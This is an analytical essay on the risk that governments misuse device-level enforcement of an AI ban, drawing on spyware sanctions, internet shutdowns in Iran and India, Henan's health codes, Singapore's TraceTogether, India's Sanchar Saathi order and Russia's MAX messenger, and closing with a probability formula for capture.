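In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying them without a licence. Feldstein and Kot say this nearly bankrupted NSO. In March 2023 President Biden prohibited federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatened American security or that foreign governments had used against activists and journalists, but he did not ban spyware altogether. In 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Dilian and others involved with Intellexa.

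WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO over the 2019 attack took nearly six years to reach a verdict. In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million. In October the judge cut this to about $4 million but permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. The ban may hurt NSO more than the damages, because the company sells access to phones and WhatsApp is one of the world's most popular messaging services.

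These controls have since weakened in several ways:

- **Ownership.** In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought control of it. The next month it named David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. It was still on the Entity List at the time.
- **Purchases.** The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The White House paused it within weeks to check it against Biden's order, and ICE lifted the pause in August 2025.
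- **Sanctions.** In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list.
- **Investment.** Graham and colleagues found that the number of American investors in spyware companies rose from 11 to 31 in 2024. Early the next year an American firm invested in Candiru, although it had been on the Entity List for more than three years.

The spyware is still used against the same kinds of people. In September 2026, researchers reported the year's first forensically confirmed Pegasus infection, on the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) also describes a warning Apple sent to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor. Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026)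 quotes a Serbian digital rights group calling this the country's biggest wave of spyware yet. In October, Citizen Lab traced infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to Candiru's software, according to eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026).

Feldstein and Kot predicted this in 2023. Two earlier market leaders, Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team, had collapsed or shrunk after scandals, and their customers moved on to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Penalties can ruin a company without reducing demand for what it sells. They may still help, since a government that has to use a cheaper, cruder tool will probably break into fewer phones.

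### What changes when the function is in every device

Spyware costs money for each person watched, so governments have to choose whom to watch. Poland paid 25 million zloty, or about 43,000 zloty for each of the 578 people (roughly $12,000 at 2017 exchange rates), not counting any later fees or the salaries of the officers who listened. Watching 1% of Poland's 38 million people at that price would have cost over 16 billion zloty. If every device had a compulsory function, using it against one more person would cost almost nothing. The known Polish targets were mostly prominent people, but a cheap system could reach the volunteers who put up posters.

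Victims would also find it harder to prove abuse. When Citizen Lab finds Pegasus on a lawyer's phone, it can show that something is wrong because the spyware should not be there. Enforcement software would be on every phone legitimately, so evidence of misuse would have to come from the authority's own records, such as the list of what the software searched for or the reason for cutting off a licence. In Poland, investigators could examine records like these only after the people who had kept them left office.

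Other differences make AI enforcement look safer. Pegasus is built to read everything on a phone, so officials did not have to modify it to use it on a political rival. A chip that only counted arithmetic operations would reveal nothing about a lawyer's conversations unless an update changed its function. The Polish experts' findings about NSO's remote access are a warning against leaving updates to one party.

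The stated purpose of device-level enforcement could also be narrower than that of spyware. Almost any politician can become a suspect in a corruption or national security case, so the Greek and Spanish services could justify watching theirs. It would be much harder to claim that a newspaper editor was training a forbidden AI model on a laptop, though the authorities might need only a suspicion to let the editor's licence lapse.

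The governments would also be different. Those that bought Pegasus wanted access to people's phones, and some probably intended to target opponents from the start. A treaty would give device controls to many governments that never wanted them, so the share that abused them might be lower than one in five. But the European rate can't predict abuse by the autocracies that a worldwide treaty would also cover.

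## Is a central off-switch used? Internet shutdowns

Device-level AI enforcement would go further than spyware because it would also let a government switch a phone off. The closest power governments already have is the internet shutdown, in which an authority deliberately disrupts internet or messaging access. Shutdowns are easier to study than spyware because outsiders can often measure them, and researchers have recorded them for years in both autocracies and democracies.

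### From order to blackout

A shutdown usually starts with an official who has, or claims, the legal power to suspend communications. The official sends an order to the companies that run the networks, and their engineers carry it out. The engineers can withdraw routing announcements, the messages other networks use to find a route to theirs. Or they can leave the routes in place and filter the traffic, which allows exceptions for approved users or websites.

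The order has no effect until the companies obey it. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's authorities ordered mobile operators to join a nationwide communications shutdown. Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that Alireza Rafiei, who ran the second-largest operator, Irancell, took about two hours to block phone calls. L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran* quotes an estimate of an hour to an hour and a half. Irancell's majority shareholders, who have state backing and ties to the security forces, replaced him with a military veteran. Nobody told the South African company MTN, which owns 49% of Irancell, before he was replaced. The government controlled some of the internet infrastructure directly, but it needed Irancell's help to switch off a domestic mobile network with about 70 million active SIM cards.

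A remote stop that worked through expiring licences could leave out the operator, so nobody in Rafiei's position could hesitate.

| | Internet shutdown | Remote stop on devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Several network companies | Whoever signs the licences or commands |
| Usual smallest target | A district, a network or an app | One machine |
| What the owner keeps | Everything stored on the device | Possibly nothing |
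| Who can detect it | Outside monitors who measure traffic | The owner and the authority |
| Ways round it | Satellite terminals, or VPNs if only some sites are blocked | An unregistered machine |

### How often governments use it

The digital rights group Access Now documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Just over half of the 2025 shutdowns happened in two countries, with at least 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India, according to Rosson and Anthonio in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, lists only 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, according to Mitchell in *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*. Access Now counted 906 in the last three of those years alone.

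Both organisations broadly define a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes communications unusable for a particular population or place, but they count events differently. Access Now treats a whole exam period as one shutdown, however many times the authorities cut the connection, and found 11 exam shutdowns in 2025. The Internet Society found 59. Most of the gap comes from Iraq, where six exam periods contained 52 separate cuts. Counting each of those cuts would raise Access Now's figure to 57.

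That difference should make the Internet Society's total larger, but it is smaller, probably because the two groups rely on different evidence. Access Now collects news reports and accounts from local partners, which pick up shutdowns in single townships in Myanmar's civil war. The Internet Society relies more on network measurements, which often miss small areas and mobile connections. Access Now also counted the 14 hours in January 2025 when TikTok was unavailable in the United States, while the Internet Society records no shutdown in North America. Neither list is complete. Access Now had catalogued 17 domestic shutdowns in Russia for 2025 while its partners were reporting hundreds or thousands of local disruptions. The 8% rise in its worldwide total since 2023 could come entirely from better reporting.

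Access Now gives these triggers for 2025:

| Trigger | Shutdowns | Share of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 40% |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 20% |
| Elections | 12 | 4% |
| School exams | 11 | 4% |

Six of the election shutdowns also appear under protests. The rest of the 313 had other triggers, such as religious holidays. The Internet Society's records are less useful here because they list the motive for 389 of the 916 events only as "government action".

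Authorities in 21 countries, about one in nine worldwide, cut or blocked communications around protests or elections in 2025. This count excludes the Central African Republic, which lost service because of a disruption in neighbouring Cameroon. The 21 include countries with elected governments, such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Panama. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns.

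In the Internet Society's data, 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less. Shutdowns during exams raise that share, since Iraq's last about two hours each, so it is a poor guide to how long a government that feels threatened will keep a country offline.

### Iran: from a blunt cut to a list of exceptions

Iran has shut down its internet repeatedly since 2019, and the methods have changed. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by a project that measures internet outages, describes four episodes:

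- In November 2019, during protests, operators mainly withdrew their routing announcements. Iran was almost completely offline for about five days.
- In September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody, the authorities cut only mobile networks and only at night, for around 100 hours over two weeks. Fixed lines stayed on, which limited the economic damage.
- In June 2025, during the war with Israel, they filtered traffic for about four days and let approved services through.
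- On 8 January 2026, with protests spreading, they cut almost everything. The blackout took down even the domestic network and the special SIM cards that had kept working in 2025, which suggests that officials acted in a hurry.

Iran's January blackout lasted nearly 20 days, and a massacre took place during it. By 12 February, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths, including members of the security forces, and was still investigating 11,730 more. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) accused the authorities of cutting internet access to hide the extent of the crackdown.

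The government shut down the internet again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. This time it had an ordinary military justification, because an army under attack has good reason to worry about its communications. NIAC's *Iran's two-wave internet blackout* accepts that point but notes that the shutdown continued after the ceasefire of 8 April. It ended on 26 May, so 48 of its 88 days came after the ceasefire. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide shutdown the organisation has recorded.

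A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct economic loss from the 88-day shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). That comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion in total, and indirect losses may have been twice as large. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. In Tehran, data at times cost around 100 times its normal price.

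These losses did not end the shutdown quickly, but they led the government to allow more exceptions. Senior officials already had SIM cards with access to the global internet, and the government extended them to some professions. On 14 April it announced "Internet Pro", which connected authorised businesses and state bodies to the global internet while everybody else stayed on the domestic network. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) found signs of this in its measurements, including a small rise in traffic on Irancell. Each exception made the blackout easier for the government to sustain and gave people with access a privilege they could lose.

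The economy probably helped end the shutdown. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had campaigned on a freer internet, lobbied security officials to lift the restrictions and ordered the reopening on 25 May. The next day a court suspended the new body that had approved the order, as Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026) reports. Connections came back, but two days later traffic was only about 40% of its earlier level. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in late June users still struggled to reach Instagram and TikTok, even through VPNs.

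The off-switch also depends on the state controlling the cables and masts. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, reports an Iranian deputy communications minister's warning that if Starlink, the satellite internet service, spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Iran had already made unauthorised use of satellite internet equipment a crime in 2025. An AI regulator would have a similar problem with unregistered computers, and a similar reason to punish people for owning them.

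### India: a switch with rules

India has used shutdowns more than any other democracy. It accounts for 404 of the 916 shutdowns recorded by the Internet Society, and almost all of India's were confined to a region or district. Under regulations issued in 2017, only a home secretary, the top civil servant in the national or a state home ministry, could normally order a suspension. In urgent cases a senior official with delegated authority could issue the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A review committee made up entirely of civil servants then had to check the order within five working days.

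A major test of the rules came in August 2019, when the national government revoked Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy and cut the region's communications. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown. On 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not suspend the internet indefinitely, that any suspension had to be necessary and proportionate, and that officials had to publish every order so that people could challenge it. It also required a review of any suspension every seven working days.

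But the court told officials to review their own orders rather than restoring the connection itself. Officials brought back slow mobile data that month, at first only for a list of approved websites, and high-speed mobile data did not return until February 2021. The episode lasted more than 550 days, the longest shutdown in a democracy recorded in the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

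Many officials elsewhere ignored the ruling. In 2023 Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, reported that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once in the three years after the ruling, and that 11 of the 18 had not published their orders. They counted 127 shutdowns, of which 54 concerned protests and 37 were meant to stop cheating in exams. A parliamentary committee had found in 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department kept a record of shutdowns across the country, so nobody could easily check whether officials were obeying the court.

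The government later wrote some of the court's requirements into its regulations. They now limit each order to 15 days and require officials to publish it, but civil servants still review the orders. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017. The rules may have contributed to the drop, though it came years after the ruling and officials have other ways to restrict access. In December 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs for two months. Police reportedly enforced the ban partly by searching phones for forbidden apps, and penalised around 800 people.

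### State ownership and state violence

Rafiei's dismissal suggests that ownership matters, since Irancell's owners could remove a manager who was slow to obey. Research on African elections points the same way. In a 2018 article in the *International Journal of Communication*, Tina Freyburg and Lisa Garbe compared presidential elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Shutdowns were more likely in authoritarian countries and where the state owned most of an internet provider. However, only a handful of those elections had a shutdown, and authoritarian governments are also more likely to own telecoms companies, so the study can't cleanly separate the two causes.

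A ministry that held the keys to device licences would be in a stronger position than any state owner of a phone company, because its own staff could carry out a shutdown order without having to find engineers at the company to do it.

The best-known study of shutdowns and violence concerns Syria. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by government forces with the dates of network blackouts. She found that large blackouts coincided with larger offensives, which suggests that the government cut communications as part of its military operations. Fighting can also damage cables and power stations, so some outages may not have been deliberate.

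Access Now found that 70 of the 313 shutdowns in 2025, or 22%, coincided with grave abuses such as murder or torture in the same place. This does not prove that the shutdowns made the abuses possible, especially since 40% of all shutdowns took place in wars. The count is also probably too low, because blackouts hide evidence of abuses.

Shutdowns may not calm protests. In 2019 research on India, Jan Rydzak found that they were associated with an increase in violent protest, while their effect on peaceful demonstrations was unclear. One explanation is that organisers who can't send messages can't keep a crowd disciplined. Governments keep ordering shutdowns anyway, so evidence that a device stop was ineffective might not discourage governments from using it either.

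### Whether a precise switch is used more

Regional shutdowns make up 55.8% of the shutdowns the Internet Society has recorded, and they tend to last longer than national ones. Its researchers think this is because regional shutdowns limit the economic and reputational damage. Iran's move from a total blackout towards lists of exceptions supports this view. This evidence suggests that such damage restrains rulers mainly when shutdowns are indiscriminate.

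Another possible explanation for India's numbers is that officials in each of its 28 states can order a shutdown without asking Delhi. Iraq mostly cuts off the whole country at once, yet it has the second-highest total because of its exams. So the number of people who can order shutdowns, and how ordinary their reasons are, may matter as much as how precisely shutdowns can be targeted. Both explanations are worrying for device-level enforcement, since a system for millions of personal computers would probably need many officials able to issue stop orders.

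Broad blocks also provoke people who would otherwise stay out of politics. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration rules. Mass protests followed, in which more than 75 people reportedly died. The government lifted the ban within days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. If the government had been able to disable the phones of a few hundred organisers instead, most Nepalis would not have noticed. Remotely disabling one laptop costs the economy almost nothing, so it would not create the pressure that built up on Iran's government.

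### From emergency to routine

Exam shutdowns show how readily officials use an off-switch once they have one. Iraq has cut the internet during national exams every year since 2016. Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps each year for the same reason, and Kenya has blocked Telegram during secondary school exams three years running. Cheating is a real problem, but disconnecting a country does far more harm, and pupils can still cheat by phone call.

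Governments can shut down the internet during exams without persecuting anyone, so these shutdowns are weak evidence of capture but good evidence that the threshold for using an off-switch falls. If AI rules tightened every year, officials would constantly be stopping machines for legitimate reasons, and a stoppage over an editor's lapsed licence would be one among thousands.

Laws passed for emergencies also get used for other purposes. In March 2025 Papua New Guinea's police minister shut down Facebook for two days under a law that the government had justified as a measure against terrorism and cybercrime. The stated concerns were misinformation and pornography. The shutdown coincided with the prime minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case.

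Shutdowns may also spread between countries. The Internet Society found that, among countries with no shutdown on record, 9.5% of those bordering a country that had one the previous year had their first, against about 1% of the others. Neighbours often share wars and crises, so this doesn't prove that governments copy each other.

New governments have differed on whether to keep the power to shut down the internet. Syria's government still cuts the internet nationwide during exams, as the Assad regime did before rebels overthrew it in December 2024. In Bangladesh, protesters in 2024 forced out a government that had cut the internet to suppress them, and in 2025 the authorities proposed a law under which nobody could shut it down "under any circumstance".

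## What happens when the purpose is public safety? Health codes and compulsory apps

An AI ban would reach people's phones and laptops as a safety measure, and many people would probably accept it as one. Covid apps and anti-fraud software are a closer match than Xinjiang's compulsory app, which targeted religion from the start and is a poor guide to what would happen next. Governments introduced the Covid and anti-fraud tools against dangers that most people recognised, and some of these tools did the good that officials had promised.

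### Henan: red codes for bank customers

During the pandemic, people in China needed a colour-coded app on their phones to go almost anywhere. A green code let them into public places. A red code was meant for people with Covid and their close contacts, who had to quarantine and could not enter public venues or use transport. Cities began introducing the codes in early 2020, and most ran their own version alongside the national one.

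In April 2022 four rural banks in the central Chinese province of Henan closed their online services, then stopped paying out at the counter too. They had attracted savers from across the country, reportedly by offering much higher interest than the big state banks. Police were investigating a suspected fraud involving a shareholder. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest outside the banking regulator, and in mid-June their health codes started turning red. Phoebe Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors and sent them home.

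According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided to change the colours of the depositors' health codes. They had two officials who handled social stability and health codes, and a deputy manager at the city's big data company, make the changes. Feng ran the social governance department of Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre and was also a senior member of the local Communist Party commission responsible for social stability. Because he held both posts, he could use the epidemic controls to try to prevent a protest without convincing a separate health agency that the depositors were infectious.

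Feng's group turned 1,317 people's health codes red, though only 446 of them had reached Henan. The other 871 were elsewhere and found out when they scanned a Zhengzhou code from home. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, one woman in Zhengzhou said the codes of four relatives on her household registration had turned red along with hers. Another woman, in the coastal city of Qingdao, got a red Zhengzhou code on 11 June. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left the city.

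The depositors exposed the scheme themselves. They could see the colour on their own phones and knew they had followed the rules, so they complained online and to journalists. The story made national news on 14 June, and the codes of the woman in Zhengzhou and her relatives turned green again the same day. The city's disciplinary authorities opened an inquiry on 17 June and announced the penalties on 22 June:

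- Feng lost his party and government posts.
- Zhang Linlin received a serious party warning and a demotion.
- Chen Chong, one of the officials who carried out the order, received a serious demerit.
- Zhao Yong, the other official, and Yang Yaohuan, the data manager, received demerits.

These were disciplinary penalties, and a Shanghai lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on a further investigation. The announcement also did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer lists, which they needed to pick out the depositors.

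Some depositors' health codes turned red again on 7 and 8 July, just over three weeks after the first red codes made the news. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) includes accounts from nine depositors from different provinces. One, a homemaker in the neighbouring province of Shandong, called Zhengzhou's city hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an overnight system upgrade. That is possible, since the reporters spoke only to depositors and could not tell whether the fault affected other people. But about 400 depositors planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that Friday, so a random fault would have been a remarkable coincidence. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary calling for severe punishment.

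Municipal officials in Zhengzhou used a working system to deal with an immediate problem that summer, without a coup, a change of leadership, new equipment or a new law. Their superiors punished them quickly, perhaps because the scandal threatened public trust in a programme the national leadership still needed. The depositors were also asking for their savings, which is an easier cause for state media to support than political reform.

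### Singapore: a promise that ministers had not checked

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. It recorded which phones had been close to each other so that health workers could find people exposed to COVID-19. The government credits it and related tools with cutting the average tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half.

On 4 and 5 June 2020 two ministers told parliament that officials would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. They had overlooked the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police demand any data for a criminal investigation. Police used that power once to request TraceTogether data, while investigating a murder committed in May 2020. The government has not said whether they made the request before or after the ministers' assurances. The suspect had not installed the app, and the police learned nothing useful.

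A member of the public uncovered the mistake, according to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021). In late October, this person asked Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, whether he was sure the code didn't apply, even in a murder case. He had his staff check, and learned that it did and that the police had already used it. Ministers spent November discussing whether to exempt the data, and in December an MP tabled a question about it. The public learned of the police power on 4 January 2021, when a junior minister confirmed it in his *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021). By then, ministers had known for about two months that their assurance was wrong and had not corrected it.

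Many Singaporeans felt cheated. In a November 2020 survey, 68% were highly confident that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, according to *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Migrant workers had more reason to worry than most. The government had made the app compulsory for them in May 2020, when it was still voluntary for citizens. Users could ask the authorities to delete their records only if they had never tested positive, and 47% of migrant workers had tested positive by mid-December.

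On 8 January the government acknowledged its error, and in early February parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping and rape. The new limits overrode any other law. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both, according to the digital ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The South China Morning Post reported that the government would have to return to parliament to widen the list.

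Several MPs wanted to widen police access to the data to cover molestation cases and crimes against vulnerable people. In his closing speech on the bill (Tan, 2021), the same junior minister agreed that this would help solve such crimes but refused, saying the government had to balance public safety against public health. He also limited requests to officers of inspector rank or above and required the criminal investigation department to approve each one.

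These limits appear to have held. In April 2022 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stated in its *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that police had not used the data for any offence since the murder inquiry. In early 2024 the government dismantled the system and deleted the data, according to the digital ministry's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police kept only the records from the murder inquiry, in case somebody challenges the conviction. This evidence comes from the government itself, which had already given parliament one wrong assurance. Still, the government had strong reason to avoid a second scandal, and anybody who broke the rules risked prison.

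### India: an order that lasted five days

On 28 November 2025, India's communications ministry privately ordered phone makers, including Apple, Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, to put a government app called Sanchar Saathi on every new phone within 90 days. People already used the app voluntarily to block stolen phones and report fraudulent calls. The order also required manufacturers to make sure nobody disabled or restricted the app's functions, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025).

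News of the order got out within days, and Dawn's *India revokes order to preload cybersecurity app on smartphones* (2025) describes the reaction. Randeep Singh Surjewala, a senior member of the opposition Congress party, asked in parliament what legal authority the government had to require an app that users could not remove, and warned that it might contain a backdoor. Newspaper editorials and privacy campaigners also objected. Apple and Samsung planned not to comply, and industry sources said Apple had told the government it would refuse, citing the security of its phones and a worldwide policy against such mandates. Ministers defended the plan on 2 December and withdrew it the next day.

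The official explanation for the reversal was that the app had become popular enough without compulsion, with 600,000 downloads since the previous day. That is equal to less than 0.1% of India's estimated 730 million smartphones. The objections explain it better. The government had made a similar retreat five years earlier, when it softened an order for office workers to use its Covid app into a request after privacy advocates protested.

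Nobody has shown that officials planned to use Sanchar Saathi against opponents, but the way the government introduced it is more informative. It tried to put permanent software on hundreds of millions of phones through a confidential instruction to manufacturers, which prevented public debate until somebody revealed it. The Internet Freedom Foundation wanted a formal legal revocation before it relaxed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India*.

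### Russia: from optional messenger to daily necessity

Russia went through with a similar mandate. VK, a social media company controlled by a subsidiary of the state-owned gas company Gazprom, released the messaging app MAX in March 2025. In August Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a directive requiring sellers to preinstall it on all phones and tablets from 1 September, according to RT's *Russian domestic messenger app to be mandatory on all new devices*. The government promised "secure messaging and convenient digital services", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max to Come Pre-Installed* (2025). Russia had required domestic software on new devices since 2021, and MAX replaced an older VK messenger on the list.

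Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that officials justified restricting Telegram, MAX's foreign-based rival, partly by pointing to scammers. MAX appears to have some protective use. According to a security report relayed by www1.ru (2025), it blocked over 700,000 phone numbers in 2025 and helped the interior ministry detain more than 40 suspected fraudsters. Those figures come from the app's own operators.

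The Russian state then made MAX hard to do without. It blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and began blocking Telegram on a large scale in March. Russians increasingly need MAX for government services, including enrolling a child in school. Dawn (2026) reports that MAX is also on the "white list" of services that stay online during internet blackouts. MAX's press service said the app had 100 million users by March 2026.

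InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, studied the Android version between March and May 2026 by capturing its traffic before encryption. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) describes these findings:

- MAX has no end-to-end encryption, so VK's servers can read every message.
- The app copies the user's whole address book to VK, including the numbers of people who have never joined.
- Anybody can look up a registered phone number and watch for over 15 minutes when its owner is online. The owner receives no notice.
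- When the app detects a VPN, it tells the user to switch it off before sending a message. Many Russians need a VPN to read independent news.
- VK can switch many functions on or off for a single account from its own servers, without an update and with no sign on the screen.

The per-account control matters most for AI enforcement, because an inspector who bought a phone, reverse-engineered the software and found it harmless would know only how it behaved on that phone on that day. InterSecLab's results have the same limit.

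The VPN check is already a form of political control, because it makes people choose between the uncensored internet and an app they need for state services. New accounts also receive 25 recommended channels, including state media, pro-war journalists and former president Dmitry Medvedev, according to Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026).

Evidence that the authorities use MAX against particular people is thinner. InterSecLab collected none. The first known punishment for content on MAX came on 3 March 2026, when a court in southern Russia fined Ivan Kazhan 1,000 roubles over his profile picture. Caucasian Knot's *An Abinsk resident received the first fine in Russia for extremist content* (2026) reports that the picture showed his tattoo of an eight-pointed star, which the authorities treat as the symbol of an "extremist" prison movement.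 Police could see the picture without any secret function in the app. The case had little to do with dissent, but Russia has also banned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's organisations as extremist, so police could bring the same charge against his supporters. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported in March that two groups that monitor such prosecutions knew of no other case on MAX.

In a more troubling case, Russian authorities arrested Timur Kilin, a 21-year-old security specialist, for treason in November 2025. He had publicly called MAX "a disgusting product" and reported flaws in it to the developers. According to The Record's *Russia arrests young cybersecurity entrepreneur on treason charges*, Russian media suggested that this criticism had drawn official attention, but the details are classified, so nobody outside the security services can assess the case.

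On 25 September 2026 VK added a clause to MAX's privacy policy that lets it process information about how people interact with channels, including which ones they join and leave. VK says it will use this to personalise content. Leonid Yuldashev of the digital rights group eQualitie expects the data to reach the security services because MAX, unlike Telegram, complies with Russian rules that require it to pass data to the FSB, the domestic security agency (The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026)). Those rules also require registered services to keep messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for up to three years, according to RKS Global (2026), a research group that studies the app.

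Some fears about MAX are exaggerated. Frenkel (2026), in *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia's Messaging App Max*, warns that urban legends distract people from the real risks. InterSecLab checked the common worry that MAX lists every other app on the phone. It found code for this, but the code never ran during testing and lacked the permission it would need.

### Comparing the cases

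| System | Launch to first political or police use | Who decided | Who exposed it | What officials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henan health codes | A little over two years | A city department head and his deputy | The depositors, online and through the press | The red codes, though some returned in July |
| TraceTogether | Two to seven months | Police, under a general power | A citizen's question, then an MP's | Police access outside seven types of crime, then the whole system |
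| Sanchar Saathi order | No such use known | The national communications ministry | The press | The whole order, after five days |
| MAX | About eleven months, for the fine | The prime minister for preloading, local police for the fine | Journalists and outside researchers | One network check; preloading continues |

These times are approximate. The health code figure measures the time until the first mass misuse that the authorities admitted, and there may have been earlier, smaller ones. The MAX figure starts at the app's release, but police noticed Kazhan's picture only five months after preloading began. Even the longest of these intervals is short compared with an AI ban meant to last for decades.

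Fairly junior officials made the decisions about particular individuals. Under Singapore's general criminal procedure code, a police sergeant could demand the data, and Feng was a city official. National leaders decided that people should have the software, but they did not choose whose code turned red. A safeguard that bound only ministers would not have covered Feng or the sergeants.

Whether these uses came to light depended heavily on what the targets could see. The Henan depositors noticed at once because the system had to show its result on their screens. A phone owner in Singapore would never have known that police had asked for their records, and the request became public only because someone asked a minister about it. With device-level AI enforcement, people would notice if their laptop stopped working, but they would not notice if it was being searched.

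These measures were easiest to reverse before the software was on people's phones. India's government could abandon its order without removing anything. In Russia, outside pressure has achieved little. After researchers publicised in March 2026 that MAX was checking whether users could reach Telegram and WhatsApp, the app dropped those two services from its checks, but it still reports on the rest of the user's network.

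### Systems that stayed within bounds

As with spyware, these cases came to light because something went wrong, or because somebody feared it would. A contact-tracing system that only traced contacts and then closed would have attracted little attention. Most Chinese cities had their own health codes, and Zhengzhou's is by far the best-documented case of officials using one to stop a protest. Misuse may have been rare, or it may have been common among people who had no fellow victims to compare experiences with.

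Singapore's TraceTogether after February 2021 is the best example of a system that stayed within its limits. It shows that a government can set narrow limits on a system already in use, even after breaking a promise about it. Australia had gone further in May 2020 with a law that barred police from its contact-tracing app's data altogether. When Singaporean MPs raised the Australian model, Tan replied that every country was different.

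TraceTogether was also less tempting to misuse than a health code, because it mainly recorded who had been near whom. Officials could use a health code to shut a named person out of public life within minutes. Device-level AI enforcement would combine both functions. Singapore's system ended because the emergency did. The law let a minister decide when the country no longer needed the system, and by January 2024 that was an easy decision. A minister in charge of an AI ban would not reach a similar point, because the knowledge needed to build dangerous AI would still exist.

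## How likely capture is

In about half the world's countries, nobody would need to capture a device-level enforcement system, because an authoritarian government would control it from the start. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, based on the judgements of more than 4,000 scholars and other experts. Some countries are close to the dividing line, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, or 47% to 59% of the total.

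The balance is worse by population. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world, live in autocracies. That figure depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy that holds elections. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) notes that another dataset, the Lexical Index, still counts India as a democracy. Classing India as a democracy would cut the share to about 56%.

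If a government controls its courts, no one else can enforce its promise not to switch off critics' laptops. China already has most of the powers a device system would provide, so a treaty would change little for people there. Autocracies that can't afford a police post on every corner would gain more. The number of closed autocracies, V-Dem's least democratic category, also grew from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

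### A formula for democracies

Let h be the chance, in any one year, that a government willing to misuse the system takes office in a democracy. Let s be the chance that the safeguards fail at some point while that government is in power. Multiplying them gives the yearly chance of capture, hs. A country gets through one year without capture with probability 1 − hs, and through T years in a row with probability (1 − hs)^T. The chance of capture within T years is therefore:

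1 − (1 − hs)^T

If h is 2% and s is 50%, then hs is 1%, and the chance of capture over 30 years is 26%. If hs is 2%, the chance is 45%.

Small risks also add up across countries. Suppose 20 democracies each face a 1% risk every year that the government captures the system. Over 30 years, that makes 600 country-years. The chance of no capture in any of them is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%, so at least one government would almost certainly capture its system.

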